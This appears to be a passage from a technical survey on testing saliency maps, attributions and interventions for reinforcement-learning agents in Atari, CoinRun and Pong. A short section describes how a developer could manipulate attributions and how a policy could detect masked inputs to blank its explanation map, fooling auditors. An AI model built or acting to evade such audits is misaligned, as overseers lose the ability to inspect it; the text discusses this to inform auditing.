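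A method can seem to fail a randomisation test for a harmless reason. LIME hides combinations of image segments and fits a simple model to the results. The edges in its maps stayed similar after the network's weights were randomised. Huber and colleagues think this happened because LIME divides the picture into the same segments whatever the weights are.

Passing the check is only weak evidence that a method's explanations are correct. A method that calculated the right scores for the braking car but swapped the labels "distance" and "light" would still pass, because the swapped scores depend on the weights just as much. Huber and colleagues use the check only to find methods that don't work at all.

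### Deleting and inserting inputs

A deletion test hides the inputs one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the policy's output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly, so the area under the output curve should be small. An insertion test starts with every input hidden and reveals the highest-ranked inputs first, so a good ranking should give a large area.

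Suppose the braking car is in the near state and hidden inputs take their far-state values. The table shows the braking probability after zero, one and two steps, rounded to 0 or 1, with the area in brackets.

| Test | Policy A, distance first | Policy A, light first | Policy B, either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0, 1, 1 (0.75) | 0, 0, 1 (0.25) | 0, 1, 1 (0.75) |
| Deletion | 1, 0, 0 (0.25) | 1, 1, 0 (0.75) | 1, 1, 0 (0.75) |

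For policy A, the ranking that puts distance first correctly gets the better result on both tests. For policy B, no ranking could improve on the seemingly poor deletion area of 0.75, because either input alone makes the car brake. The areas are therefore useful for comparing two rankings of one policy, but not explanations of different policies. They also depend only on the order of the scores, not their size, so an explanation that gave distance 0.51 and the light 0.49 would do as well on policy A as one that gave them 1 and 0.

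*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common variant that measures the agent's performance instead of a single output. Researchers remove the features or states that an explanation marks as critical, and a larger drop in performance counts as higher fidelity.

These tests are partly circular when the explanation itself comes from removing inputs. Suppose a map ranks patches by how far the output falls when each one is turned black. A deletion test that also blackens patches starts with the top-ranked patch, so no other first choice could lower the output more.

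A deletion test can even support a wrong map if both use the same replacement value. Replacing policy A's distance reading with 0 wrongly gives distance almost no importance at d = 4. A deletion test that also uses 0 would not reveal the error, but one that uses 16 would. Huber and colleagues left out deletion because they felt it was too similar to how removal methods create their maps. Insertion reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a map and a test can still share a replacement value.

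### Retraining and planted inputs

Deletion and insertion run the policy on pictures unlike any from its training, so the output may change just because the picture is unfamiliar. Retraining avoids this problem. The experimenter removes the top-ranked inputs from all the training data, trains a new network, and measures how much worse it performs. Because the new network learned without those inputs, a loss of performance means that they carried information the remaining inputs didn't.

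But retraining shows whether the task requires a variable more than whether the original policy uses it. A car retrained without distance drives just as well using the light, so an explanation that correctly ranks distance first for policy A would score zero.

Planting an input gives a clearer answer because the experimenter knows that the policy has a reason to use it. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* planted hint pixels, and its maps marked them when they were informative. In some frames the maps also marked the ball, but nobody knew how much those agents relied on the ball, so the experiment could not show whether the maps were right to mark it. Planted inputs are also usually small, sharp and highly informative, which makes them easier to detect than most natural inputs.

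In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt the Atari 2600 console in software to get a test system that is complex but completely known. Their two versions reproduce the memory and screen of a reference emulator exactly on all 64 supported games. Gradients can flow from a pixel back to the joystick or to a byte of the game's program, so researchers can compare an attribution with the machine's real workings. Maier et al. cite an earlier experiment in which neuroscientists applied their standard methods to the same family of processor. The results looked meaningful but did not recover how the processor was organised.

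The system provides known answers about the console but not about an agent that plays on it. Its gradients are also inexact. A yes-or-no branch in a program has no useful gradient, so the software takes the exact branch but substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve. If the curve is too steep, the gradient almost vanishes. A wrong attribution could therefore come from either the explanation method or the substitute gradient.

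### The Atari benchmark

Huber and colleagues compared five removal methods: SARFA; the blurring method from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*; LIME, with three ways of dividing up the picture; occlusion, which slides a coloured patch over the picture; and RISE, which averages the results of many random masks. They tested the methods on agents for four games. The agents for Breakout and Space Invaders played very well, but those for Pac-Man and Frostbite played badly.

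In the weight-randomisation check, the blurring method depended little on the output layer, and LIME had its problem with edges. The other three passed.

For the insertion test, Huber and colleagues took 1,000 states from each game, covered each picture with either black or random colours, then uncovered it 84 pixels at a time. They measured either the chosen action's value q, which mostly reflects how good the state is, or the action's advantage over the state's value. The table gives the method with the highest average area in each case, with a randomly generated map's score in brackets.

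| Game | q, black | Advantage, black | q, random colours | Advantage, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) |
| Breakout | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |
| Frostbite | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | Random map 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | Random map 0.89 |

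No method did best in every test. SARFA did best on the advantage in three games when the test used black, which fits its purpose of explaining the choice between actions. When the test used random colours, the best method sometimes barely beat a random map, and in two cases the random map did best. Its lead in those two cases was only 0.02, far less than the variation between states, so they are effectively ties.

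Many of these differences reflect how closely the replacement value used to make the map matches the one used in the test. When Huber and colleagues switched occlusion from black patches to grey ones, its q score for Pac-Man with random colours rose from 0.54 to 2.98, the highest of any method.

The methods were also tuned on the insertion test, by trying 4,918 combinations of settings on ten Pac-Man states. The results therefore show roughly how well each method can do on this test, and a method may do worse with settings chosen for another purpose.

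### Whether the rankings held

Later benchmarks produced different rankings. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) added gradient-based methods, which Huber and colleagues had not tested. It used Breakout, Pong and four environments whose states are lists of numbers, including a commercial basketball game with 520 inputs. Two tests set the most or least important inputs to zero and count how often the policy keeps its action. Two others add a little random noise to those inputs and measure how much the output changes.

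In Breakout, adding noise to the pixels each method ranked as important moved the output by 1.75 to 1.81 for three gradient-based methods, compared with 1.23 for SARFA and 1.37 for the blurring method. Xiong and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are significantly more faithful on images. Their Pong results are less clear, because SARFA (2.38) and the blurring method (2.35) scored higher than two of the three gradient-based methods on the same test.

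The tests also favoured gradients in two ways. First, adding a little noise measures sensitivity to small changes, as a gradient does. Second, Xiong and colleagues ranked the inputs by raw score and by absolute score, then kept the better result. Methods with negative scores therefore had two different rankings to pick from, while SARFA and the blurring method, which the benchmark treats as giving only positive scores, had one.

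For lists of numbers, the best method on the zeroing tests was their own, TabularSHAP, which trains decision trees to imitate the policy and computes Shapley values for the trees. The two pairs of tests disagreed sharply about it in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart:

| Method in Cart Pole | Action kept, important inputs zeroed | Action kept, unimportant inputs zeroed | Output change, noise on important inputs | Output change, noise on unimportant inputs |
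|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 13% | 96% | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| GradientSHAP | 27% | 83% | 0.66 | 0.31 |

TabularSHAP identified the important inputs almost perfectly according to the zeroing tests. The noise tests gave the opposite result, since noise on the inputs it rated unimportant changed the output more than noise on those it rated important. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the imprecision of noise tests. Another possible reason is that the trees learn which action the policy takes, but not how its output responds to small changes in the inputs.

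Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, compared their method VisionMask with five others, including SARFA, RISE and LIME, in six games and simulations. The order of RISE and SARFA depended on the test, even for the same Ms. Pac-Man agent. RISE scored better on insertion (45.7 against 15.6, where higher is better), while SARFA scored better on deletion (18.8 against 26.2, where lower is better).

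VisionMask had the best insertion score in every environment, and the best deletion score in all but one. It also led on a third measure, which dims each pixel according to the map and checks whether the agent still takes the same action. That result is weak evidence, because VisionMask trains on nearly the same objective. An uninformative map can also score well on this measure. In the racing game Enduro, RISE preserved the action in 90.3% of states, although its maps marked almost the whole picture.

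Both benchmarks also reward stability, meaning that the explanation changes little when the input changes slightly. A map that never changed would get a perfect score. RISE was the most stable method in all six of Zuo and colleagues' environments, but its maps were nearly uniform, so there was little in them to change.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses a prediction test instead of these curves. A language model reads an explanation of a policy for the open-world game Crafter, then predicts what the policy will do in a state it hasn't seen. The policies behave distinctly, so general knowledge of the game should not be enough to predict their actions. But accurate predictions don't guarantee that the explanation is faithful. From the explanation "The car brakes when an obstacle is near", a reader could predict every action of policy B in ordinary driving, even though the explanation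 leaves out the light.

### What attributions cannot guarantee

Some questions cannot be answered from attributions, so better tests cannot fix every problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Complete attributions add up to the change in output from a baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

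Suppose two policies use only distance, and both brake with probability 0.9 at d = 4 and 0.1 at the baseline, d = 16. As the obstacle gets further away, the first policy's braking probability falls steadily, while the second's rises to 1 at d = 5 and then falls. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for distance in both cases, so the attribution doesn't show whether moving the obstacle slightly further away from d = 4 would make the car more or less likely to brake.

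The general theorem concerns any rule for inferring a model's behaviour near a given input from one feature's attribution. Sensitivity is the rule's chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is its chance of correctly reporting that it is absent, both for the least favourable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than guessing. The theorem needs two conditions besides completeness and linearity. The feature must vary continuously, with part of the baseline outside the range in question, and the class of models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Moderately large neural networks meet the second condition. The warning light, which is only on or off, does not meet the first.

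The proof covers the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the datasets with named features, but every method was close to guessing on images. These networks were classifiers and predictors, not policies, though the theorem applies to any sufficiently rich class of models.

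Several uses of attribution remain valid despite this result. Attributions are reliable for linear models. Gradients correctly describe the effect of sufficiently small input changes. An attribution can also correctly measure what it was defined to measure, such as how credit for the difference from the baseline divides among the inputs.

It is also possible to ask the policy directly, by changing the feature and running the policy again. Suppose the output can change no faster than L per unit of the feature, and someone wants to detect any change of at least ε within a range of width δ. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random trials never raise a false alarm and detect such a change with probability of at least

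1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, ten trials give 0.89 and twenty give 0.99. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features can act together. In one example, checking ten pixels jointly takes about 20,000 runs. In the car example, a single run with the obstacle far and the light on can distinguish policy A from policy B, but someone has to think of trying that combination.

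*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a different limit, which concerns retraining. When two inputs are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. No single ranking can then match every model, stay the same after retraining and always place one input above the other. Averaging over many models gives a stable ranking, but the two inputs tie. A ranking can still be faithful to one particular policy, though it may not hold for a retrained one.

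### Manipulating an explanation

The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues also implies that a developer could manipulate an explanation. For any behaviour near a given state, and any attribution the developer wants a feature to have, some model has both. The smooth version of policy B was a mild example, since a stronger reaction to the light raised the light's integrated-gradients score but hardly changed how the car drove.

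Removal methods can be fooled in a different way, because they run the policy on images that never occur in play. A policy could be built to recognise a black patch and keep its action unchanged. The map would then be blank even over objects that determine the action in ordinary play. Auditors can make this harder by replacing the removed pixels in several ways and not announcing them in advance.

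### Experiments with people

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* tested whether saliency maps help people judge agents, using a case with a known answer. In the test, 31 students watched videos of two Breakout agents, one that relied on hint pixels and one that had to play without useful hints. They then watched the same videos with saliency maps. After each viewing, they said which agent had the more robust strategy.

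| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent without useful hints (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent that relied on hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

After seeing the maps, seven more students gave the right answer, but 13 of the 31 still didn't. Everyone saw the maps second, so some of the improvement could come from watching the videos twice. The students' answers about the first agent's main source of information are clearer evidence that the maps helped. Before seeing the maps, 67.7% named the ball, and afterwards the same share named the hint pixels.

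Puri and colleagues tested SARFA by giving 15 chess puzzles to 40 fairly strong players, showing each puzzle with or without a map of the pieces that mattered for the engine's move.

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.0 seconds |
| Blurring method's score | 40.84% | 71.0 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' score | 24.60% | 102.3 seconds |

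The two older kinds of map made players less accurate than no map. (The paper's text describes the maps from Iyer and colleagues' score as marginally better than none, which contradicts these figures.) The maps explained the engine's move, so a good map hinted at the solution. The study therefore shows that SARFA can point players to the relevant pieces, but it did not test whether the players understood how the engine chose its move.

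Puri and colleagues also asked three experts to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA matched the majority's choices better than the older methods did. This measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, since an engine might find the same move by relying on different pieces.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested understanding more directly by scoring how well 124 non-experts understood an agent in a simple strategy game. Participants saw saliency maps, bars that divided the agent's expected reward into types, both, or neither. Only the group that saw both scored significantly higher, in the statistical sense, than the control group, which saw neither. Maps alone may have had a small effect that groups of this size could not detect.

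A 2021 study led by Tobias Huber, who also led the Atari benchmark, combined saliency maps with summaries that show an agent's behaviour in selected situations. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that the maps were lacking in that study, so it pairs the summaries with reward bars instead. The Atari benchmark paper cites the 2021 study as a sign that simply showing users the maps may not be enough.

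Zuo and colleagues obtained a much more favourable result for VisionMask. They showed 63 people nine decisions with saliency maps, and over 89% found the maps helpful for understanding the agent. But participants only answered yes or no, and the researchers describe no comparison with other maps or with showing no map. Participants were asked whether the explanation matched their own understanding and seemed reasonable, so a plausible but unfaithful map could have scored just as well.

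Xiong and colleagues report that TabularSHAP helped engineers find a software bug in the fighting game Naraka: Bladepoint. Computer-controlled players kept attacking twice before a special move, although experts attack only once. The explanation pointed to an input that marked the special move as unavailable. Engineers found that, after an attack, the game did not register that the character was still on the ground. Fixing the bug solved the problem. The Shapley values led the engineers to the right input even though they described trees that imitated the policy, not the policy itself.

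## From highlighted inputs to causes of behaviour

The engineers who fixed the bug in Naraka: Bladepoint treated the attribution only as a lead. Published explanations of trained agents have often gone no further than such a lead. A researcher sees a bright region on a saliency map, watches the agent play, and infers a strategy that would explain both.

In a well-known example from Breakout, skilled agents often open a tunnel in the wall of bricks that lets the ball reach the top rows. Saliency maps can highlight the area around the tunnel. The natural conclusion that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels rests on two assumptions that the map does not establish: that the network recognises a tunnel wherever one appears, and that the agent moves its paddle in order to send the ball there.

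Both assumptions can be false even if the map correctly shows which pixels affect the network's output. Suppose that blurring the pixels around the tunnel does change the output. This would happen if the network detected tunnels, but also if it responded to any gap in that corner of the screen, or if it used the bricks there to estimate how many points were left to win. All three networks could produce the same map. To tell them apart, someone would have to move the tunnel elsewhere on the screen.

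### Changing the picture and changing the game

An Atari game keeps its state in memory, including the position of the ball, the remaining bricks and the score. At every step, the game's program draws a picture from this state, and the network turns the picture into an action:

game state → pixels → network → action

Saliency methods change the pixels. Blurring the ball leaves it where it was in the game and produces an off-distribution picture that the game would never draw. An experimenter can instead move the ball in the game's memory. The game then draws a normal picture with the ball in its new place, and play continues from there, showing what the agent does next.

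In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen classify changes by what they alter.

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | changed | same | same | Blurring a patch of the picture |
| Semantics-preserving | changed | changed | same | Mirroring the bricks, so that the tunnel is on the other side |
| Fat-hand | changed | changed | changed | Moving the player to a new position |

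In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" manipulation is one that accidentally changes something else that matters. Mirroring the bricks is a suitable test of the tunnel hypothesis because an agent that aims at tunnels should respond the same way to a mirrored tunnel.

### Forty-six claims, three with further evidence

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour, from 11 papers, that relied on saliency maps. All 46 treated the bright regions as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. One concerned an agent for Ms. Pac-Man whose maps suggested it had memorised its routes. When the researchers added a pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training, the agent ignored it and kept to the path.

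Some of the other claims were impossible to test as worded. One was that an agent in Seaquest had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. It is unclear what observation could show that the agent had not misunderstood the diver. To avoid such claims, Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed pattern:

{objects} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {a representation}, resulting in {a behaviour}

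For Breakout, the claim would be that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, and that it therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel. An experimenter can test this by moving the tunnel and checking whether the saliency and the paddle's movements shift to match.

### Moved bricks, altered scores and displaced enemies

Atrey and colleagues tested three such claims with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter set any part of the game state. They made gradient, blurring and object-masking maps for each.

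The first test shifted the bricks in Breakout sideways. Saliency around the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency pattern did not carry over to the new position. Saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's location as well as its presence.

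This test measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent might still aim at a moved tunnel even though its saliency map looks different. The result therefore weakens the inference from the map that the agent aims at the tunnel more than it weakens the claim itself.

The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the player must cover every passage while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency maps as the player's character. Because the game is deterministic, the agent may have used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways and recorded the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in the score's saliency, measured with object-masking maps.

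| Displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Replaced by a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 |
| Started at 3,000 and then lowered at every step | 0.119 |

All four changes affected the agent's reward, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course as before. Even the largest correlation accounts for less than 8% of the variation. (The paper's text reports all but one of the correlations as statistically insignificant, but three of the four are significant by the paper's own figures.) Some of the correlation may arise because the researchers set saliency to zero after the agent died, which is also when its reward stopped growing.

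The maps correctly highlighted the score, since changing it changed how well the agent did. But they did not show what the agent used the score for or which changes to it would harm the agent's performance most.

The third claim was that enemies are salient because the agent has learned to identify nearby ones and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first measured the correlation between each enemy's saliency and its distance from the player over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They then moved the enemies closer or further away and measured the correlation again. A negative correlation means closer enemies were more salient.

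| Enemy | Masking, ordinary play | Masking, enemy moved | Blurring, ordinary play | Blurring, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

(The masking figure of −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030, which would fit the published p-value of 0.35.)

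In the blurring maps from ordinary play, closer enemies were somewhat more salient in all five cases. Atrey and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary play shows no substantial correlation is therefore too strong for these maps. When the researchers moved the enemies, the relation disappeared in four of the five cases. Something that usually accompanies a nearby enemy, such as its position in the maze, may have caused most of the original correlation. But the samples with moved enemies were smaller, so a weak effect of distance remains possible. As in Breakout, the test did not measure whether the agent avoided the enemies.

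Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring an agent's behaviour, not for explaining it. A map can suggest a hypothesis, but testing it takes an experiment.

### Editing a network that plays CoinRun

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, followed attribution with an experiment of this kind. They studied an agent for CoinRun, a game in which the player dodges buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. They used integrated gradients to attribute the agent's value estimate to a hidden layer, then grouped that layer's activity into a few features. They identified features for buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left by checking which parts of the screen activated each feature most strongly.

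These features helped explain individual errors. At one point, the agent's estimated chance of success dropped from 94% to 85% for a single step. Attribution traced most of the drop to the agent's crouching figure, which had activated the buzzsaw feature.

To test whether the agent's behaviour depended on a feature, Hilton and colleagues removed it from the network. If a is the layer's activity at one point on the screen and v is the feature's direction, the edited network passes on

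a − v(v · a)/‖v‖²

which is a without its component along v. An agent without the buzzsaw feature should run into buzzsaws more often but otherwise play as before. The table shows the percentage of levels that each agent failed, by cause, in tests of 10,000 levels.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
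| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made failures at buzzsaws 34 times as common and hardly affected other failures. This is strong evidence that the feature helps the agent avoid buzzsaws. But the edited agent still did much better than the original agent did when buzzsaws were invisible, so the network must have other ways of detecting them that the attribution missed.

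The coin's attributions are harder to interpret. They usually showed the coin as a sign of success, but in training it always appears at the end of the level, along with a long wall. Hilton and colleagues point out that if the value estimate should rise by 2% at the end of a level, the network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The attributions would differ, but the estimates would be the same whenever the coin and wall appear together.

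Moving the coin tests whether an agent is heading for the coin or for the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that agents trained with the coin at the far right generally ignored a coin placed elsewhere and ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the test with the same result, but also found that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level collected coins anywhere. These results don't contradict Hilton and colleagues' attributions, because the tests used different agents and, in the 2021 study, a slightly different version of the game. An agent could also treat a visible coin as a sign of success and still head for the wall.

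### Relevance during training

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* responds to the criticism by Atrey and colleagues by measuring maps instead of judging them by eye, and then comparing the measurements with behaviour. Beylier, Selder and colleagues added up the relevance of all the pixels that belong to each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and averaged the totals over a fixed set of pictures. They repeated this throughout training. Because the pictures stayed the same, any change in the totals had to come from the network. ("Attention" here means relevance, not the attention weights that some networks calculate.)

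The study compared four learning algorithms in Breakout, with ten agents each. All the agents first shifted relevance from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before their play had noticeably improved. DQN and QR-DQN, which learn the value of each action, ended with about 60% of the relevance on the bricks, while A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly, ended with about 20%.

If these figures reflected what the agents depended on, changing the bricks should harm DQN and QR-DQN more. Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour and measured the relative change in reward:

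Δr = (reward after the change − reward before) / reward before

DQN and QR-DQN lost almost all their reward (Δr approached −1), while the reward of A2C and PPO barely changed (Δr stayed near 0). Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any agent. This control makes it unlikely that DQN and QR-DQN are sensitive to any unfamiliar colour regardless of where it appears.

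The result may not hold for every DQN agent or every colour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, turning all the bricks red left a DQN agent's score about the same (123 before and 144 after), but the score of a variant called i-DQN fell from 259 to 103. Atari agents commonly receive greyscale images, so the effect of a new colour may depend on how much it changes the bricks' brightness.

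Beylier and colleagues also built a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. The agents still gave this ball some relevance. In 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both, the agents mostly chose the ball with more relevance but sometimes went for the unrewarded one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change their preferences.

A third experiment is less conclusive. A simulated arm had to press the button that matched the colour on a screen, and its policy relied more on joint and muscle signals than on vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the policy had memorised the buttons' positions. When they trained new agents with buttons that moved, the buttons received significantly more relevance. This is consistent with memorisation, but a more direct test would be to move the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones.

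### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong provides a clear example of a misleading map. The maps of well-trained agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a person would expect a good player to watch. But *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found that the agents relied heavily on the opponent's paddle to decide where to put their own.

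They discovered this with a different kind of agent, whose policy is a decision tree over named quantities such as the distance between two objects. The tree based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. This strategy works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6%.

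Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Both the decision-tree agents and ordinary neural-network agents fell to the level of random play. After the opponent was removed from its inputs and it was retrained, the decision-tree agent could play against the invisible opponent. It scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before. The first agents therefore depended on the opponent's position, although the task doesn't require it.

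The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle as an input the agents used. But the maps would look much the same for an agent that tracked the ball and used the opponent's position only to choose a shot. Only the intervention showed that the neural-network agents could not return the ball when the opponent was hidden.

Hiding the opponent also produces an unfamiliar picture, which might have caused part of the drop. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) describes a test that avoids this problem by changing the game's memory. While the ball is moving towards the agent, the program holds the opponent's paddle where it returned the ball. Every object stays visible, but the opponent's position no longer reveals where the ball is going. The game stores the paddle's position in two memory cells and overwrites one of them at every step, so the change has to be made in the right cell.

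Against this "lazy" opponent, the score of an agent trained with PPO fell from 16.0 to −12.6, on a scale from −21 to 21. An agent trained against the lazy opponent from the start scored 18.1, so the modified game is no harder to learn. A few human players scored about the same in both versions (−13.7 and −12.2).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* repeated the test with more algorithms.

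| Algorithm | Ordinary opponent | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

IMPALA lost little, so not every agent that learns Pong depends on the opponent in this way. The difference was not predictable from ordinary scores, since IMPALA's score was among the lowest.

### Simplified games as tests

The same study applied this approach to 17 Atari games, using changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty about the same, because a lower score on a harder game may only reflect the added difficulty. To check that the changes did not make the games harder, the researchers had more than 120 people play 15 of them before and after a change. People's scores rose in 13 games and fell in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, one of the most robust algorithms, lost more than half its performance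 in 10 of the 15.

One tiny change, moving the shields in Space Invaders three pixels to the right, cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475, but PPO's only from 1,406 to 1,158. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, stopping all the cars makes the task trivial for a person, but DQN's score fell from 27 to 0. IMPALA's rose from 33 to 35.

A lower score doesn't always mean an agent relied on the wrong input. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her joey, but an agent can earn more by punching the monkeys on the way. When the researchers removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts, PPO's score dropped from 13,525 to 0. In the HackAtari experiments, a PPO agent trained on that version from the start also scored 0, because it never discovered the reward for climbing. The original agent's failure therefore reflects what it had learned to pursue more than which inputs it used.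 The Pong result is easier to interpret because the retrained agent succeeded and the change broke one specific link between two objects.

### Switching on the warning light

In the braking car example, the distance to the obstacle and the warning light are correlated, as are the positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong. Switching the light on while the obstacle is far away breaks the correlation and lets us tell the policies apart, because policy A drives on and policy B brakes.

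A second test, switching the light off while the obstacle is near, helps identify other policies, but doesn't distinguish A from B. The table adds policy C, which brakes only when the obstacle is near and the light is on, and policy D, which brakes based on the light alone.

| Test | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle far, light switched on | drives on | brakes | drives on | brakes |
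| Obstacle near, light switched off | brakes | brakes | drives on | drives on |

All four policies act alike in ordinary driving, but each has a different pattern of results across the two tests. Even B and C differ, although they have the same marginal Shapley values in the near state.

The tester has to switch on the light directly. Putting an obstacle in front of the car would turn the light on, but it would also change the distance, which makes it a fat-hand intervention. If the car saw the light through a camera, painting a bright spot on the image would be a distortion, and the car might react to the odd-looking spot. Connecting the bulb to a battery would give the camera a real picture of a lit bulb on a clear road, as would a fault that turned the light on.

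## Attention weights as a measure of importance, dense and sparse

Testing a policy by intervention takes effort because someone has to design and build the right test. Networks with attention seem to offer a shortcut. Each time such a network chooses an action, it computes weights over parts of its input, and a researcher can draw those weights as a heatmap without blurring the input or computing a gradient.

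### Queries, keys and weights

An attention layer receives a list of vectors called tokens. A token might describe a patch of the screen, an object or a sensor reading. The layer computes two vectors from each token j: a key kⱼ, which it uses for matching, and a value vⱼ, which holds the information to pass on. It compares every key with another vector, the query q, by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products. A function called softmax then turns these scores into weights:

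aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(q · kₘ)

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer's output is the weighted average of the values, h = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ. In self-attention, every token also supplies its own query, so n tokens produce an n × n table of weights.

Each attention weight multiplies a token's value, so a token adds nothing to the average if either its weight or its value is zero. A large weight therefore doesn't guarantee a large contribution, even though the weights look like shares of credit because they are positive and add up to 1.

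Attention weights can be misleading even for a policy as simple as policy A, the car that ignores the warning light. The difference between its logits is 2(10 − d). Suppose a network gives distance and light a fixed weight of 0.5 each, with a value of 4(10 − d) for distance and 0 for the light. The weighted average is 2(10 − d), so the network implements policy A. A second network implements the same policy with a weight of 0.01 and a value of 200(10 − d) for distance, and a weight of 0.99 and a value of 0 for the light. Its heatmap would show the light as almost the only important input, although the light cannot affect the braking.

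### Attention in game-playing agents

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) trained an early example on 57 Atari games. The network turned each frame into a 27 × 20 grid of tokens. Four queries, computed from the network's memory of earlier steps, each produced an attention map over the 540 grid positions. Each map supplied the weights for an average over the grid, and the part of the network that chose the action received visual information only through these four averages. The agent's median score was 407% of the human level, compared with 285% for a strong network without attention.

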